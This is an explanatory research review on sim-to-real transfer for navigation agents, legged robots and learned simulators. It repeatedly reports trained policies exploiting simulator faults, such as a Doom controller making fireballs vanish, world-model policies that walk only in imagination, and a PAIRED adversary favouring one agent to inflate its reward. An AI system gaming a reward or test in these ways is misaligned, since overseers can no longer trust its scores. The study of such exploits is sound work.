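Much of the loss came from agents that repeatedly pushed against the same obstacle. A simple escape routine can help. *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)* (2022) describes the winning system from a competition without sliding, which detected when the camera image had stopped changing and tried other directions. Pham and colleagues tested a similar routine on an agent called ETP-R1. Turning away after a blocked step raised its success rate without sliding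 from 50.5% to 57.6%, recovering about half of what it had lost. They had disabled the escape routine that comes with another agent, ETPNav, so their result for that agent probably overstates how much the complete system depends on sliding.

Their experiments had no physical robot, but *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) found that collisions were a dominant cause of failure in real-world tests. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) compared two policies on a four-legged robot, with 60 instructions each, and counted a run as successful only if the robot touched nothing. The policy adapted to strict collision rules in simulation did better. This fits the simulated results, though the tests covered only three groups of indoor scenes.

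Researchers now use the correlation measure beyond navigation. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results for robot arms with results from 752 real trials of picking up objects, and reports a correlation of 0.96 for scores and 0.98 for ranks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but with fewer real trials and larger uncertainty. A high correlation would not rule out an exploit like sliding if the policies never trained in the simulator, because they would have had no chance to learn its faults.

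## Legged robots: testing walking policies under changed actuators and friction

Habitat's sliding rule mattered only when a robot touched something, but a walking robot touches the ground almost constantly. It stays upright only if its joints push against the ground with roughly the right force at the right time. Its simulator therefore has to accurately model both the actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints) and the contact between foot and floor.

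### From a command to a force

Most walking policies don't set forces directly. They choose a target angle for each joint, and a faster control loop converts it into a torque, or turning force:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping gain × joint speed.

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) used a stiffness of 40 newton metres (Nm) per radian on a four-legged robot. At this stiffness, a joint 0.1 radians (about 6°) from its target gets 4 Nm of torque, less the damping term.

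An ideal simulated motor delivers this torque instantly and in full. A real one does not, for several reasons.

| Parameter | Effect on a real robot |
|---|---|
| Joint damping | Resists movement more as the joint turns faster |
| Joint friction | Resists movement at any speed |
| Motor delay | Makes the torque respond to an out-of-date command |
| Rotor inertia, or armature | Makes the joint slower to speed up and slow down |
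| Sensor bias | Shifts the measured joint angle by a fixed amount |
| Torque limit | Caps the force, especially at high speed |
| Ground contact | Determines how far a foot slips, sinks or bounces |

Gears magnify the inertia of the rotor, the spinning part of the motor. *Booster Lab* (2026), which describes a training pipeline for a humanoid robot, calculates the rotor's inertia at the joint as the gear ratio squared times the rotor's own inertia, so a gear ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000. The project also measured how torque falls with speed in the robot's motors and used the results to set limits in the simulator.

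Training favours motions that make full use of whatever the simulated body and motors allow. In *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025), one policy learned a backflip for the four-legged Unitree Go1 on a simplified model that ignored the inertia of the legs. The flip worked in that model, but on the real robot, extending the legs made the body harder to rotate, so it turned too little and landed on its back. The simplification did less harm to a trotting policy trained on the same kind of model, which stayed upright with a typical speed error of 0.53 m/s. Further training in a fuller simulation reduced that error to 0.28 m/s.

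### Changing the physics engine

A perturbation test usually changes parameter values but keeps the simulator's formulas. Running the unchanged policy in a second simulator also changes how the software calculates contacts and joint movements. Researchers often train in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym or Isaac Lab, which can simulate thousands of robots at once, and then test in MuJoCo, a different physics engine.

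*Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how such a test can reveal that a policy depends on ideal motors. The policy learned to reach with a humanoid's arm in a simulation that did not model the motors' forces. It succeeded in 69.9% of attempts there, but in only 46% in MuJoCo, where the arm lagged behind its commands. Changing the stiffness of the control loop did not eliminate the difference. In a smaller region that the robot needed for picking apples, the policy succeeded in 95% of 20 attempts, so its success rate depended on where it had to reach.

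A failure in the second simulator does not show which of the two is wrong, so the second needs its own check against the robot. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) validated its MuJoCo model against hardware. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* used a weaker check for a MuJoCo model of the four-legged ANYmal D. It chose four constants by comparing 108 combinations with recorded movements, then required a published walking policy to walk in the model before using the model to evaluate other policies. The paper warns that the model still differs from both the original simulator and the robot. Two simulators can also share an error, such as a floor that is too firm, and a policy that exploits it will pass in both.

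### A four-legged robot without randomisation

Xie and colleagues questioned whether walking policies need domain randomisation. They trained policies for the Laikago robot with every parameter fixed, then made one condition at a time harder until the robot could no longer balance for 10 seconds. Diagonally opposite legs swing together in a trot, while legs on the same side swing together in a pace.

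| Limit | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra load | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Lowest stiffness (normally 40) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Longest delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Steepest climb | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |

The robot's actual delay was usually below 4 ms, and the manufacturer's figure for its body mass was typically accurate to within 5%. The policies could tolerate much longer delays and larger mass errors, so they worked on the real robot without randomisation. Simulation predicted the longest delay they could tolerate well but greatly overestimated the steepest slope they could climb.

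An earlier team had needed to adapt its policies on the same robot before they worked. Xie and colleagues suspected that this was because the team had used very stiff joints and no estimate of the body's velocity. When they tried each of these choices, the policies failed on the robot even with randomised mass, inertia, stiffness and delay. Stiffer joints produce more torque for the same position error. If the ground stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target, a stiffness of 40 Nm/rad produces 4 Nm, but 160 Nm/rad produces 16 Nm.

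Randomisation also lowered the maximum trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. In most tests it did not improve tolerance to changes in the parameters that had been varied in training. Delay was an exception. Randomising only the delay during training, by up to 20 ms, raised the longest tolerable delay from 17 to 32 ms.

These results show that randomisation isn't always necessary, but they cover a limited range of conditions. The researchers did not test floor friction because it had not caused them trouble in practice. They tested one policy per gait on the real robot and expected a larger reality gap for running and jumping.

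### Random torques instead of random parameters

Training with randomised parameters covers only the errors that the simulator's parameters can represent. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that changing a parameter has the same effect as adding a torque.

Suppose a simulated joint has inertia I, so that I × acceleration = torque. The real joint has extra inertia ΔI and damping d. Its equation can be rearranged to

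I × acceleration = torque − ΔI × acceleration − d × speed.

The last two terms act as an extra torque in the original simulator. Randomising inertia and damping can produce extra torques of only these two forms, so it cannot reproduce the torque from a springy joint, which depends on the joint's angle.

Cha and colleagues therefore generated the extra torque with a small neural network. It takes the robot's movement and its contact with the ground as inputs, and outputs a torque of up to 50 Nm at each joint and a force of up to 80 N on the body. They set the network's weights randomly at the start of each episode instead of training them, so the policy has to handle many different patterns of disturbance. Half of the simulated robots train without disturbance so that the policy can still learn a normal gait.

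They compared this method with ordinary domain randomisation and with extended random force injection (ERFI), an earlier method that adds random forces without a network. All three methods also randomised the motor delay. The robot was TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. They trained the policies in Isaac Gym, then tested them in MuJoCo under three conditions, with a target walking speed of 0.8 m/s. The table gives the average speeds the robot reached.

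| Condition | Randomised parameters | ERFI | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Maximum joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Added joint stiffness | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The third condition added a spring to each joint that pulled it towards its starting position with 250 Nm per radian. At 0.2 radians (11°) from that position, the spring's torque equals the largest torque the random networks could add. Two of the three policies trained on randomised parameters collapsed, and the third made no progress. The test is severe and rather artificial, but it supports the claim that randomising a fixed list of parameters doesn't cover every error.

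In the first row, ordinary randomisation did badly even with nothing changed, which complicates the comparison. Its average shortfall of 0.38 m/s implies a root-mean-square speed error of at least 0.38 m/s. Elsewhere the paper gives an error of 0.20 m/s for the same method in nominal conditions, so the two figures can't come from the same runs. The baseline policies may have been weaker in the stiffness test for reasons unrelated to stiffness.

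A separate MuJoCo test combined soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet. All three policies trained with ordinary randomisation fell within 6 seconds. Two of the three ERFI policies fell later, at 12 and 52 seconds. All three policies trained with random networks walked for the full minute, at an average of 0.47 m/s.

### When the earlier method did worse

Cha and colleagues also returned to Isaac Gym and simulated 2,048 robots for each method, first with the parameter ranges used in ordinary randomisation and then with ranges 10% wider. The table shows how many succeeded.

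| Training | Original ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised parameters | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| ERFI | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Random networks | 99.7% | 98.4% |

ERFI did worse than ordinary randomisation here, although it had done better in all the MuJoCo stress tests. Cha and colleagues suggest that ERFI's disturbances, which were present only in training, created a harmful mismatch between training and testing. Another likely reason is that this test varied masses, sensor errors and pushes, which ordinary randomisation had included in training and ERFI had not. That can't explain why the random networks succeeded, however, because they had not trained on those variations either.

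They also interpret the drop from 94.1% to 89.5% as a sign that ordinary randomisation overfits to its training ranges. But ERFI, which randomised only the motor strength and delay, dropped by almost the same amount, so the wider ranges may instead have made the task harder. It is also unclear how much the friction changed. The text describes friction of 0.7 to 1.3 times the normal value as well outside the training range, but that falls inside the training range of 0.6 to 1.4. An appendix gives a test range of 0.4 to 1.85.

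On the real robot, all three methods worked about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. The researchers then fitted feet that were 3 kg heavier, added batteries to the body and made the robot walk on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell on the mat, while some ERFI policies and all the policies trained with random networks crossed it.

The mat test is good evidence of greater robustness, but not of policies exploiting simulator errors, because the researchers changed the surface after training. The policies that fell on the mat had worked on the floor they were meant for.

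### Correcting the motors with a few minutes of data

Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Contact-UAN*, trying to make the simulated motors more accurate. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid walking. They then reset the simulator to states from the recording, replayed the same commands for 0.48 seconds at a time, and trained a small neural network to adjust the target angles so that the simulated joints moved like the real ones. They trained new policies in simulation with this network active, then ran the policies on the real robot without it.

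The starting states must be accurate because the simulated floor is slightly soft, and a foot has to sink into it to carry weight. Placing the robot 2 mm too high halves the force from the ground, and the network would then learn to compensate for the bad starting position instead of the motor error. The researchers estimated the correct foot position from the robot's own sensors.

To measure the correction under known errors, they created three altered simulators to stand in for the real robot.

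| Change from the training simulator | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint damping | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| Joint friction | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Motor delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Angle sensor bias | 0.003 rad | 0.006 rad | 0.009 rad |
| Rotor inertia | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 2.5 |

(The paper does not define a step. If it means a physics step, the hard delay is 15 ms. If it means a policy step, the delay is 60 ms.)

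The uncorrected policy did much worse on the hard target than on the easy one. On the hard target, it stayed up for an average of about 6.5 seconds of a 20-second episode (32.6%). With a correction learned from five minutes of walking data from that target, the new policy stayed up for the full 20 seconds. When the replay started from the exact state, the correction cut the typical joint-angle error from 4.1° to 1.1°. Adding five minutes of running data brought little further improvement, even though the task included running.

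Every error in these targets affected the joints, where the network makes its corrections. The result therefore provides little evidence about errors elsewhere, such as a wrong floor model.

A simulator corrected with 6.5 minutes of recorded walking produced a running policy that, on the real robot, used 20% less torque than the uncorrected policy at similar speeds. When commanded to run at 3.0 m/s, it reached 3.1 m/s, while the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within a few seconds and triggered a safety shutdown. In a separate task that required pulling with a specified force, the correction reduced the error by 43%.

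Of these studies, the jumping experiment comes closest to showing that policies exploit ideal motors. Policies trained in the uncorrected and corrected simulators could both copy a recorded human jump on the real robot. Fey and colleagues then trained each policy further with a reward for height, calculated as the take-off speed squared divided by twice the acceleration due to gravity. Leaving the ground 10% faster raises this reward by 21%, so training strongly favours any motion that gets more speed from the simulated motors. After this training, the policy from the uncorrected simulator failed on landing, while the policy from the corrected simulator jumped higher than before and landed safely.

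Fey and colleagues say the failure is consistent with the policy exploiting errors in the actuator model. The timing supports this explanation, because the policy transferred to the real robot until training rewarded it for jump height. But higher jumps are also harder to land. They do not report running the failed policy in the corrected simulator without retraining it, which could have shown whether its simulated landing depended on the actuator model's errors.

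### Correct the simulator or widen the range

Correction and randomisation address different kinds of uncertainty. Correction suits errors that stay the same from day to day, such as a wrong value for gear friction. It lets the policy use the robot's full ability, without the loss of speed that Xie and colleagues found with randomisation. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a policy that barely drifted in simulation but drifted noticeably on an unmodified robot. Further training with a learned motor correction markedly improved the policy.

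Widening the randomisation range needs no recordings and can prepare a policy for conditions that change after training, such as a heavier load or a new floor. Finding the right width takes some experimentation. Cha and colleagues tried three ranges for ordinary randomisation and found a forward-speed error of 0.35 m/s with the narrowest, 0.20 m/s with the middle and 0.27 m/s with the widest.

Neither humanoid study compares the remedies directly. Cha and colleagues did not test a corrected simulator. Fey and colleagues trained their uncorrected policies with random sensor bias and centre of mass, but without random damping, delay or rotor inertia, so wider randomisation might have narrowed the gap.

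Jiang and Tan (2021), in *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, directly compare their method, SimGAN, with domain randomisation. SimGAN learned motor and contact parameters that vary with the robot's movement, which let an ordinary simulator imitate a soft floor. With less than 10 minutes of data from the target, policies refined in the corrected simulator outperformed policies trained with domain randomisation. However, the target was a second simulator rather than a real robot, because the researchers had limited access to robots in 2020.

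In practice the remedies work well together. Fey and colleagues needed a walking policy before they could record any data, and trained it with domain randomisation. Even in the corrected simulator, they continued to vary floor friction, terrain and pushes. It is sensible to measure the robot and randomise the surroundings, which nobody can measure in advance. However, motors also change as they heat up, and the correction network does not capture that.

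### An adversary that helped one agent and hindered the other

Choosing a range by hand is difficult, so some researchers train an adversary to choose the conditions. An adversary rewarded only for the policy's failure, like the one Spooner and Savani used for market makers, can make a task impossible if nothing limits its power. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis and colleagues proposed PAIRED to avoid this.

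PAIRED trains two agents on the same task, a protagonist and an antagonist. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how much more return it could have obtained:

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible task because both agents fail. Its reward is highest for tasks that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet, which give the protagonist something useful to learn. The antagonist also trains to increase regret, while the protagonist trains to reduce it.

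In the 2020 paper, an adversary applied extra torques to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper. With no limits on its strength, an adversary rewarded only when the agent failed drove the agent's return to zero. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable, and the policy trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

Dharna and colleagues describe another attempt by the same team, in which the adversary could change a joint's resistance during an episode of a robotics task. Training failed because the adversary apparently told the two agents apart, applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. Dharna and colleagues do not explain how this attempt relates to the published hopper experiment.

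Suppose that with the same joint resistance the antagonist scores 80 and the protagonist 70, so the regret is 10. If the adversary loosens the joint for the antagonist and stiffens it for the protagonist, the scores might become 100 and 20. The regret, and with it the adversary's reward, rises to 80, although the protagonist has no new weakness to correct.

The researchers did not establish how the adversary recognised the agents. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two agents may have begun to move differently, so the adversary could tell from the robot's current state which agent was in control. The antagonist could also have learned to return to recognisable states.

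The regret formula assumes that both agents face the same conditions. They did in PAIRED's maze experiments, because the adversary finished each maze before either agent entered it. An adversary that reacts during the episode can give one agent easier conditions than the other. Setting the joint's resistance before the episode and using the same values for both agents would prevent this, but the adversary could then no longer respond to what the robot does. The random networks of Cha and colleagues respond to the robot's movements without favouring either agent, because they aren't trained on a reward.

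## Learned simulators: a copy of Doom and a model of a four-legged robot

Fey and colleagues used a small neural network to correct the motors in a physics simulator. A learned simulator, also called a world model, replaces the whole physics engine with a network. Its prediction errors can be hard to find because they vary with the system's state and the action taken.

### Running a network on its own predictions

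The network trains on recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. To use the network as a simulator, a program starts from a recorded state. The policy chooses an action, the network predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the input for the next step. Errors can build up during this process, called a rollout, because only the first prediction starts from a recorded state.

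Suppose the network adds a new error ε at every step and multiplies the existing error by a factor g. The error after k steps is then

eₖ = g × eₖ₋₁ + ε.

After 100 steps, the error is about 20ε if g is 0.95, 100ε if g is 1, and 2,600ε if g is 1.05. Checking single predictions measures ε but not g.

Errors are also likely to be largest where there are no data, because training compares the network's predictions only with recorded data. Suppose an engineer records the car on the bend at speeds between 5 and 15 m/s. The true limit is 18.5 m/s, so the recording contains no examples of the car leaving the road. A network trained on it may therefore predict that the car also holds the road at 30 m/s. A policy rewarded for speed will then drive at 30 m/s.

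The physics simulator had the wrong friction value, but the car still left the road above 21.0 m/s. In the learned simulator, the car may stay on the road at any speed, even if the predictions are perfect at every recorded speed.

### A copy of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a controller inside a learned copy of a scenario from the video game Doom. The player moves left and right to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 episodes is above 750.

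They first recorded 10,000 episodes in which the player acted at random. One network learned to compress each image to 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the player's action and a memory of the game so far. It also predicted whether the player was about to die. The learned game ended whenever the predicted probability of death exceeded 50%, according to the conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018).

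The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers and trained entirely inside the learned game. An evolutionary algorithm tried 64 versions of the controller at a time and used the most successful to generate the next 64.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game.

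Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the learned game was an approximation that did not reproduce even the number of monsters correctly. The controller also received the prediction network's memory as input, which they compare to giving a player access to a game engine's internal state. Because this memory helps determine what happens next in the learned game, the controller could learn which movements pushed the memory into a state where no fireball followed.

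### Making the learned game more random

The prediction network outputs probabilities for several possible next states, and the program picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing at the next step. That chance stays at 10% when τ = 1, rises to 16% when τ = 1.3, and falls to about 3 in 10 billion when τ = 0.1. A higher temperature also makes the fireballs' paths less predictable.

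Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then ran them in the real game. The table gives average survival in time steps, with the standard deviation across episodes.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
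| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost to the time limit in the learned game but did no better than a random player in the real one. At τ = 0.1, the monsters never fired, so any behaviour would have earned the same score and the controller had no opportunity to learn to dodge. This differs from the failure in which the controller's movements extinguished fireballs, because here it did not need a trick to survive.

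The controller scored highest at τ = 1.15, where the learned game was harder than the real one. At 1.30, it scored lower but more consistently.

The scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber could not use them to find the best setting, 1.15. They had to run controllers in the real game, which is much harder to do with a robot than with a video game. The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, not between training runs, so some of the difference between 868 and 1,092 may be due to luck in training.

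Much like domain randomisation, temperature stops a controller from relying on one exact sequence of events, but it doesn't supply information missing from the recordings. Recordings of random play were enough for this simple task. For harder ones, Ha and Schmidhuber propose a cycle in which the controller plays the real game, the prediction network trains on the new recordings, and the controller trains again in the improved copy. This gives the network data from the situations the controller steers into.

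### The Robotic World Model on real robots

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used a similar cycle to train walking policies. Its learned simulator uses body measurements such as speed, tilt and joint angles instead of images. It takes the last 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, and predicts the next one. In training, it predicts eight steps in a row from its own output, so it learns to handle its own errors.

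They first trained this simulator on 6 million transitions from a physics simulator. Then they repeatedly collected new data with the current policy, updated the network and trained the policy in rollouts of 100 steps (2 seconds).

Early in training, the network predicted a higher reward than the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploiting small optimistic errors in the model. The gap narrowed as training continued, which is consistent with new data correcting those errors.

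The finished policies worked on two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1, without further training. They followed speed commands and stayed upright after unexpected impacts. Outside the learned simulator, the tracking reward, which measures how closely a robot follows its commands, was 0.90, the same as for a policy trained in the usual way in a physics simulator. Li and colleagues nevertheless say their method falls short of well-tuned training in an accurate physics simulator. They see more use for it where nobody can build an accurate or efficient one.

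### A recording without a fall

In November 2026, Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, completed the tests for *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, which checks this system in detail. Li and colleagues had released their code, a trained simulator and one recording. Singh rebuilt the simulator, confirmed that its outputs matched the original's exactly, and trained new versions on the recording.

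He did most of this on a 2017 laptop. He had no physical robot, so he tested policies in the hand-built MuJoCo model from the previous section, where the original authors' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

The recording has 10,000 rows and covers 200 seconds. It shows a simulated ANYmal D trotting on flat ground, with about twenty different speed commands. The robot never falls.

Singh trained three single-network simulators on this recording and then trained policies in them. At most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall. In the physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true states leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

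The policies that always fell had earned returns of 3.79 to 5.13 in their simulators. A policy trained in the simulator released by Li and colleagues earned 2.07 there but fell in only 10% of episodes in the physics model. A high return in the simulator followed by complete failure outside it suggests exploitation, but other differences between the simulators weaken this comparison. The released simulator had trained on about 750 times as much data, and it allowed a penalty for uncertain predictions, which a single network can't calculate. If the reported return of 2.07 includes that penalty, the penalty explains part of the difference in returns.

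The lack of falls in the data is probably not the whole explanation either. Singh checked eight falls by the released simulator's own policy, and the simulator also missed all of them, yet its policies could walk.

The policies differed more clearly in how far they strayed from the recording. Singh measured the distance between the training data and the states and commands that each policy produced in its simulator. Compared with the original authors' policy, this distance was 6.6 to 7.9 times as large for the policies that always fell and 1.9 times as large for the policy trained in the released simulator. Policy training also used a much wider range of speed commands than the recording, and only 12.8% of the training commands were close to a recorded one. Like the car at 30 m/s, the failed policies operated where no one had tested the simulator's predictions.

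### A penalty for disagreement

One way to keep a policy near the data is to train several networks and lower the reward wherever their predictions differ. Networks trained on the same recording tend to agree on situations it covers well and to disagree elsewhere. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, a follow-up to their first paper, used five predictors and changed the reward to

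penalised reward = reward − λ × disagreement.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper defines disagreement as the variance of the five predictions, but the released code uses the standard deviation. The first author told Singh that this was intentional.

In this follow-up, the policy could not collect new data to correct the simulator's errors. With λ at 0.5 or below, it earned high rewards in the learned simulator but collided with things or failed to walk under the true dynamics. It walked with λ at 1, but with λ at 2 or above it stood still or made small, useless movements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty needs careful tuning and may need a different value for each task.

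They also compared the method with and without the penalty on three simulated robots. The penalty helped most in the walking tasks, where policies trained without it collided and fell.

In the follow-up, Li and colleagues also recorded about an hour of walking by a physical ANYmal D, trained a policy on those data without any physics simulator, and ran it on the robot. To their knowledge, this was the first time anyone had trained a walking policy in a model learned entirely from existing recordings and used it on hardware.

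This recording contained no falls or collisions either. Li and colleagues argue that the narrow data helped, because the simulator only had to be accurate for ordinary walking and the penalty discouraged the policy from doing anything else. Their result is the best evidence that a recording without falls can be enough, though their recording was 18 times as long as Singh's.

### How the penalty can fail

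Singh found that the penalty did not fix his own simulators. He rebuilt the five-predictor version using the 200-second recording and trained two policies in it. One stood still, and the other fell in every episode in the physics model.

He then generated 6 million transitions in the physics model, including heavily disturbed and random movements, and trained a new simulator on them. A policy trained in that simulator learned to end the episode immediately, with its imagined episodes shrinking from 228 steps to one over 2,000 updates.

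Suppose walking earns 1 per step and the penalty weight λ is 1. If the predictors disagree by 0.5, each step is worth 0.5 and an episode of 100 steps earns 50. If they disagree by 1.5, each step loses 0.5. A full episode then loses 50, while an episode that ends after one step loses only 0.5, so the best policy is to fall over immediately. The predictors disagreed by 0.46 on average when the original authors' policy walked in the released simulator. Singh kept the same penalty weight, but in the simulators he trained from scratch on physics data, the average was between 1.08 and 2.04.

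Singh points out that these simulators had other faults. He scaled the robot's measurements differently from Li and colleagues, and training covered only about a tenth of the 6 million transitions. The simulators' failure therefore doesn't show that broader data are useless.

Even in the released simulator, the disagreement underestimates the size of errors, though it ranks them well. After 100 steps, its rank correlation with the error was 0.90. (A rank correlation compares only the order of two sets of values, and is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed.) But only 4.6% of errors at that point were smaller than the disagreement, whereas about 68% would be if it were an accurate standard deviation.

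To cover 68% of errors, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. A larger λ could correct a constant shortfall, but this one grows during the rollout, so a λ that was right for the first step would leave the penalty at step 100 too small by a factor of 4.7.

The five predictors aren't independent, which is part of the problem. Each shares 89% of its parameters with the others, and the released code feeds the average of their predictions back to all of them at every step. When Singh instead fed each predictor its own predictions, the figure rose from 4.6% to 33%.

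### Better predictions and worse policies

Judging a learned simulator by how well it predicts the next step of a recording, as engineers often do, can favour the wrong simulator. Singh compared training on eight consecutive predictions, as Li and colleagues do, with training in which every prediction starts from a true recorded state. The second method had 10% less error than the first at one step ahead, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368.

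The difference lies in the factor g. Over 2 seconds, a small error grew about 3.4-fold in simulators trained to predict only one step ahead, but shrank to about 0.4 of its size in those trained on eight of their own predictions. This supports the training method of Li and colleagues, although their released simulator amplifies small errors and still predicts well.

Low prediction error also failed to identify the simulators that produced walking policies. Singh made 18 copies of the released simulator and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further, on data from his physics model. He trained two or three policies in each copy and ran them in the physics model. At each time step, a policy scored

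exp[−(speed error² + turning error²) / 0.25],

and it scored zero after a fall. Speed errors are in metres per second, so an error of 0.5 m/s with no turning error scores 0.37. The original authors' policy averaged 0.94 and standing still averaged 0.07. Singh introduced this score because an earlier measure had ranked two simulators whose policies stood still third and fourth out of nine. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

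| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 |

All 18 copies predicted the physics model more accurately than the released simulator did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. The three copies with the lowest error one step ahead all failed, as did the three with the lowest error eight steps ahead.

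Most of the copies were less accurate than the released simulator when predicting further ahead. Only two had a lower error at 100 steps, the length of the rollouts used in policy training. The experiment therefore shows that short-range accuracy is a bad guide to policy quality, but not that simulators more accurate over the whole rollout gave worse policies. It is unclear whether the 100-step error is a good guide, because its rank correlation with the walking scores was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65.

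Singh does not know why the copies failed. One possible reason is that he measured errors along recorded commands, while a policy in training gives different commands and can reach states where the predictions are worse. Another is that the penalty for walking increased, because the predictors' disagreement rose in all the copies except those fine-tuned for five steps on walking data, where it stayed at its original level. If that explains the failures, the policies were too cautious rather than exploiting optimistic errors. The falls don't show which explanation is right, because a policy could fall after using a movement that works only in the simulator or because it has learned to end the episode early.

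### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

A different check worked better than the eight-step error, which ranked the simulators partly in reverse. Singh ran the original authors' policy, which walks in his physics model, inside each of the 18 copies and the released simulator. He recorded how well the policy followed its commands and how much the predictors disagreed. Both measures had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the scores of the policies later trained in those simulators.

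Like policy training, this check runs the simulator with a policy that reacts to its predictions. It also revealed a problem that prediction error did not show in one of the simulators trained on 6 million transitions. The trusted policy fell in 39% of that simulator's imagined episodes and never fell in the released simulator, even though the released simulator was less accurate at 1, 8 and 100 steps.

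The evidence for the check is still preliminary. Singh committed to his decision rules before training the policies, and this comparison was secondary. His two primary questions were whether the growth rate of small errors ranks simulators better than the one-step error does, and whether a physical consistency test, which compares the predicted joint angles with the predicted joint speeds, ranks them better than the eight-step error. With only 19 related simulators, the results settled neither question.

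All 19 copies also derive from the released simulator, so the trusted policy may only measure how far each copy has moved from it. The policies trained in the copies were undertrained because Singh's laptop limited him to 500 updates. Even the policies trained in the released simulator fell in about a third of episodes.

The results cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh tested nothing on hardware. His audit is a single-author preprint that no independent group has reproduced. The two papers by Li and colleagues appeared at conference workshops, according to the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026). The audit doesn't contradict the hardware results, because the failures he found came from simulators that he had retrained or altered, and the unaltered one produced walking policies.

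The check also requires a policy that already works on the real system or in a reliable physics model. A team that builds a learned simulator because it has neither would have no such policy.

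## Physics-engine faults: hide-and-seek and other exploits outside the parameter list

A physics engine is easier to inspect than a learned simulator because engineers can read its code. Policies still exploit faults that the engineers missed, and these faults need not involve a wrong parameter value. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo engine. The teams exploited the engine's handling of collisions and the designers' added rules for movement and boundaries.

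### Hide-and-seek

In hide-and-seek, one to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with boxes, ramps and walls. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Hiders earn 1 point per step if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite score. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, seekers can't move and nobody scores.

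In early versions of hide-and-seek, the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run away backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. The designers enclosed the play area with walls and added a penalty for leaving it. In the published game, an agent loses 10 points if it goes too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies at every step, it outweighs the benefit of staying hidden, which earns at most 2 points a step more than being seen.

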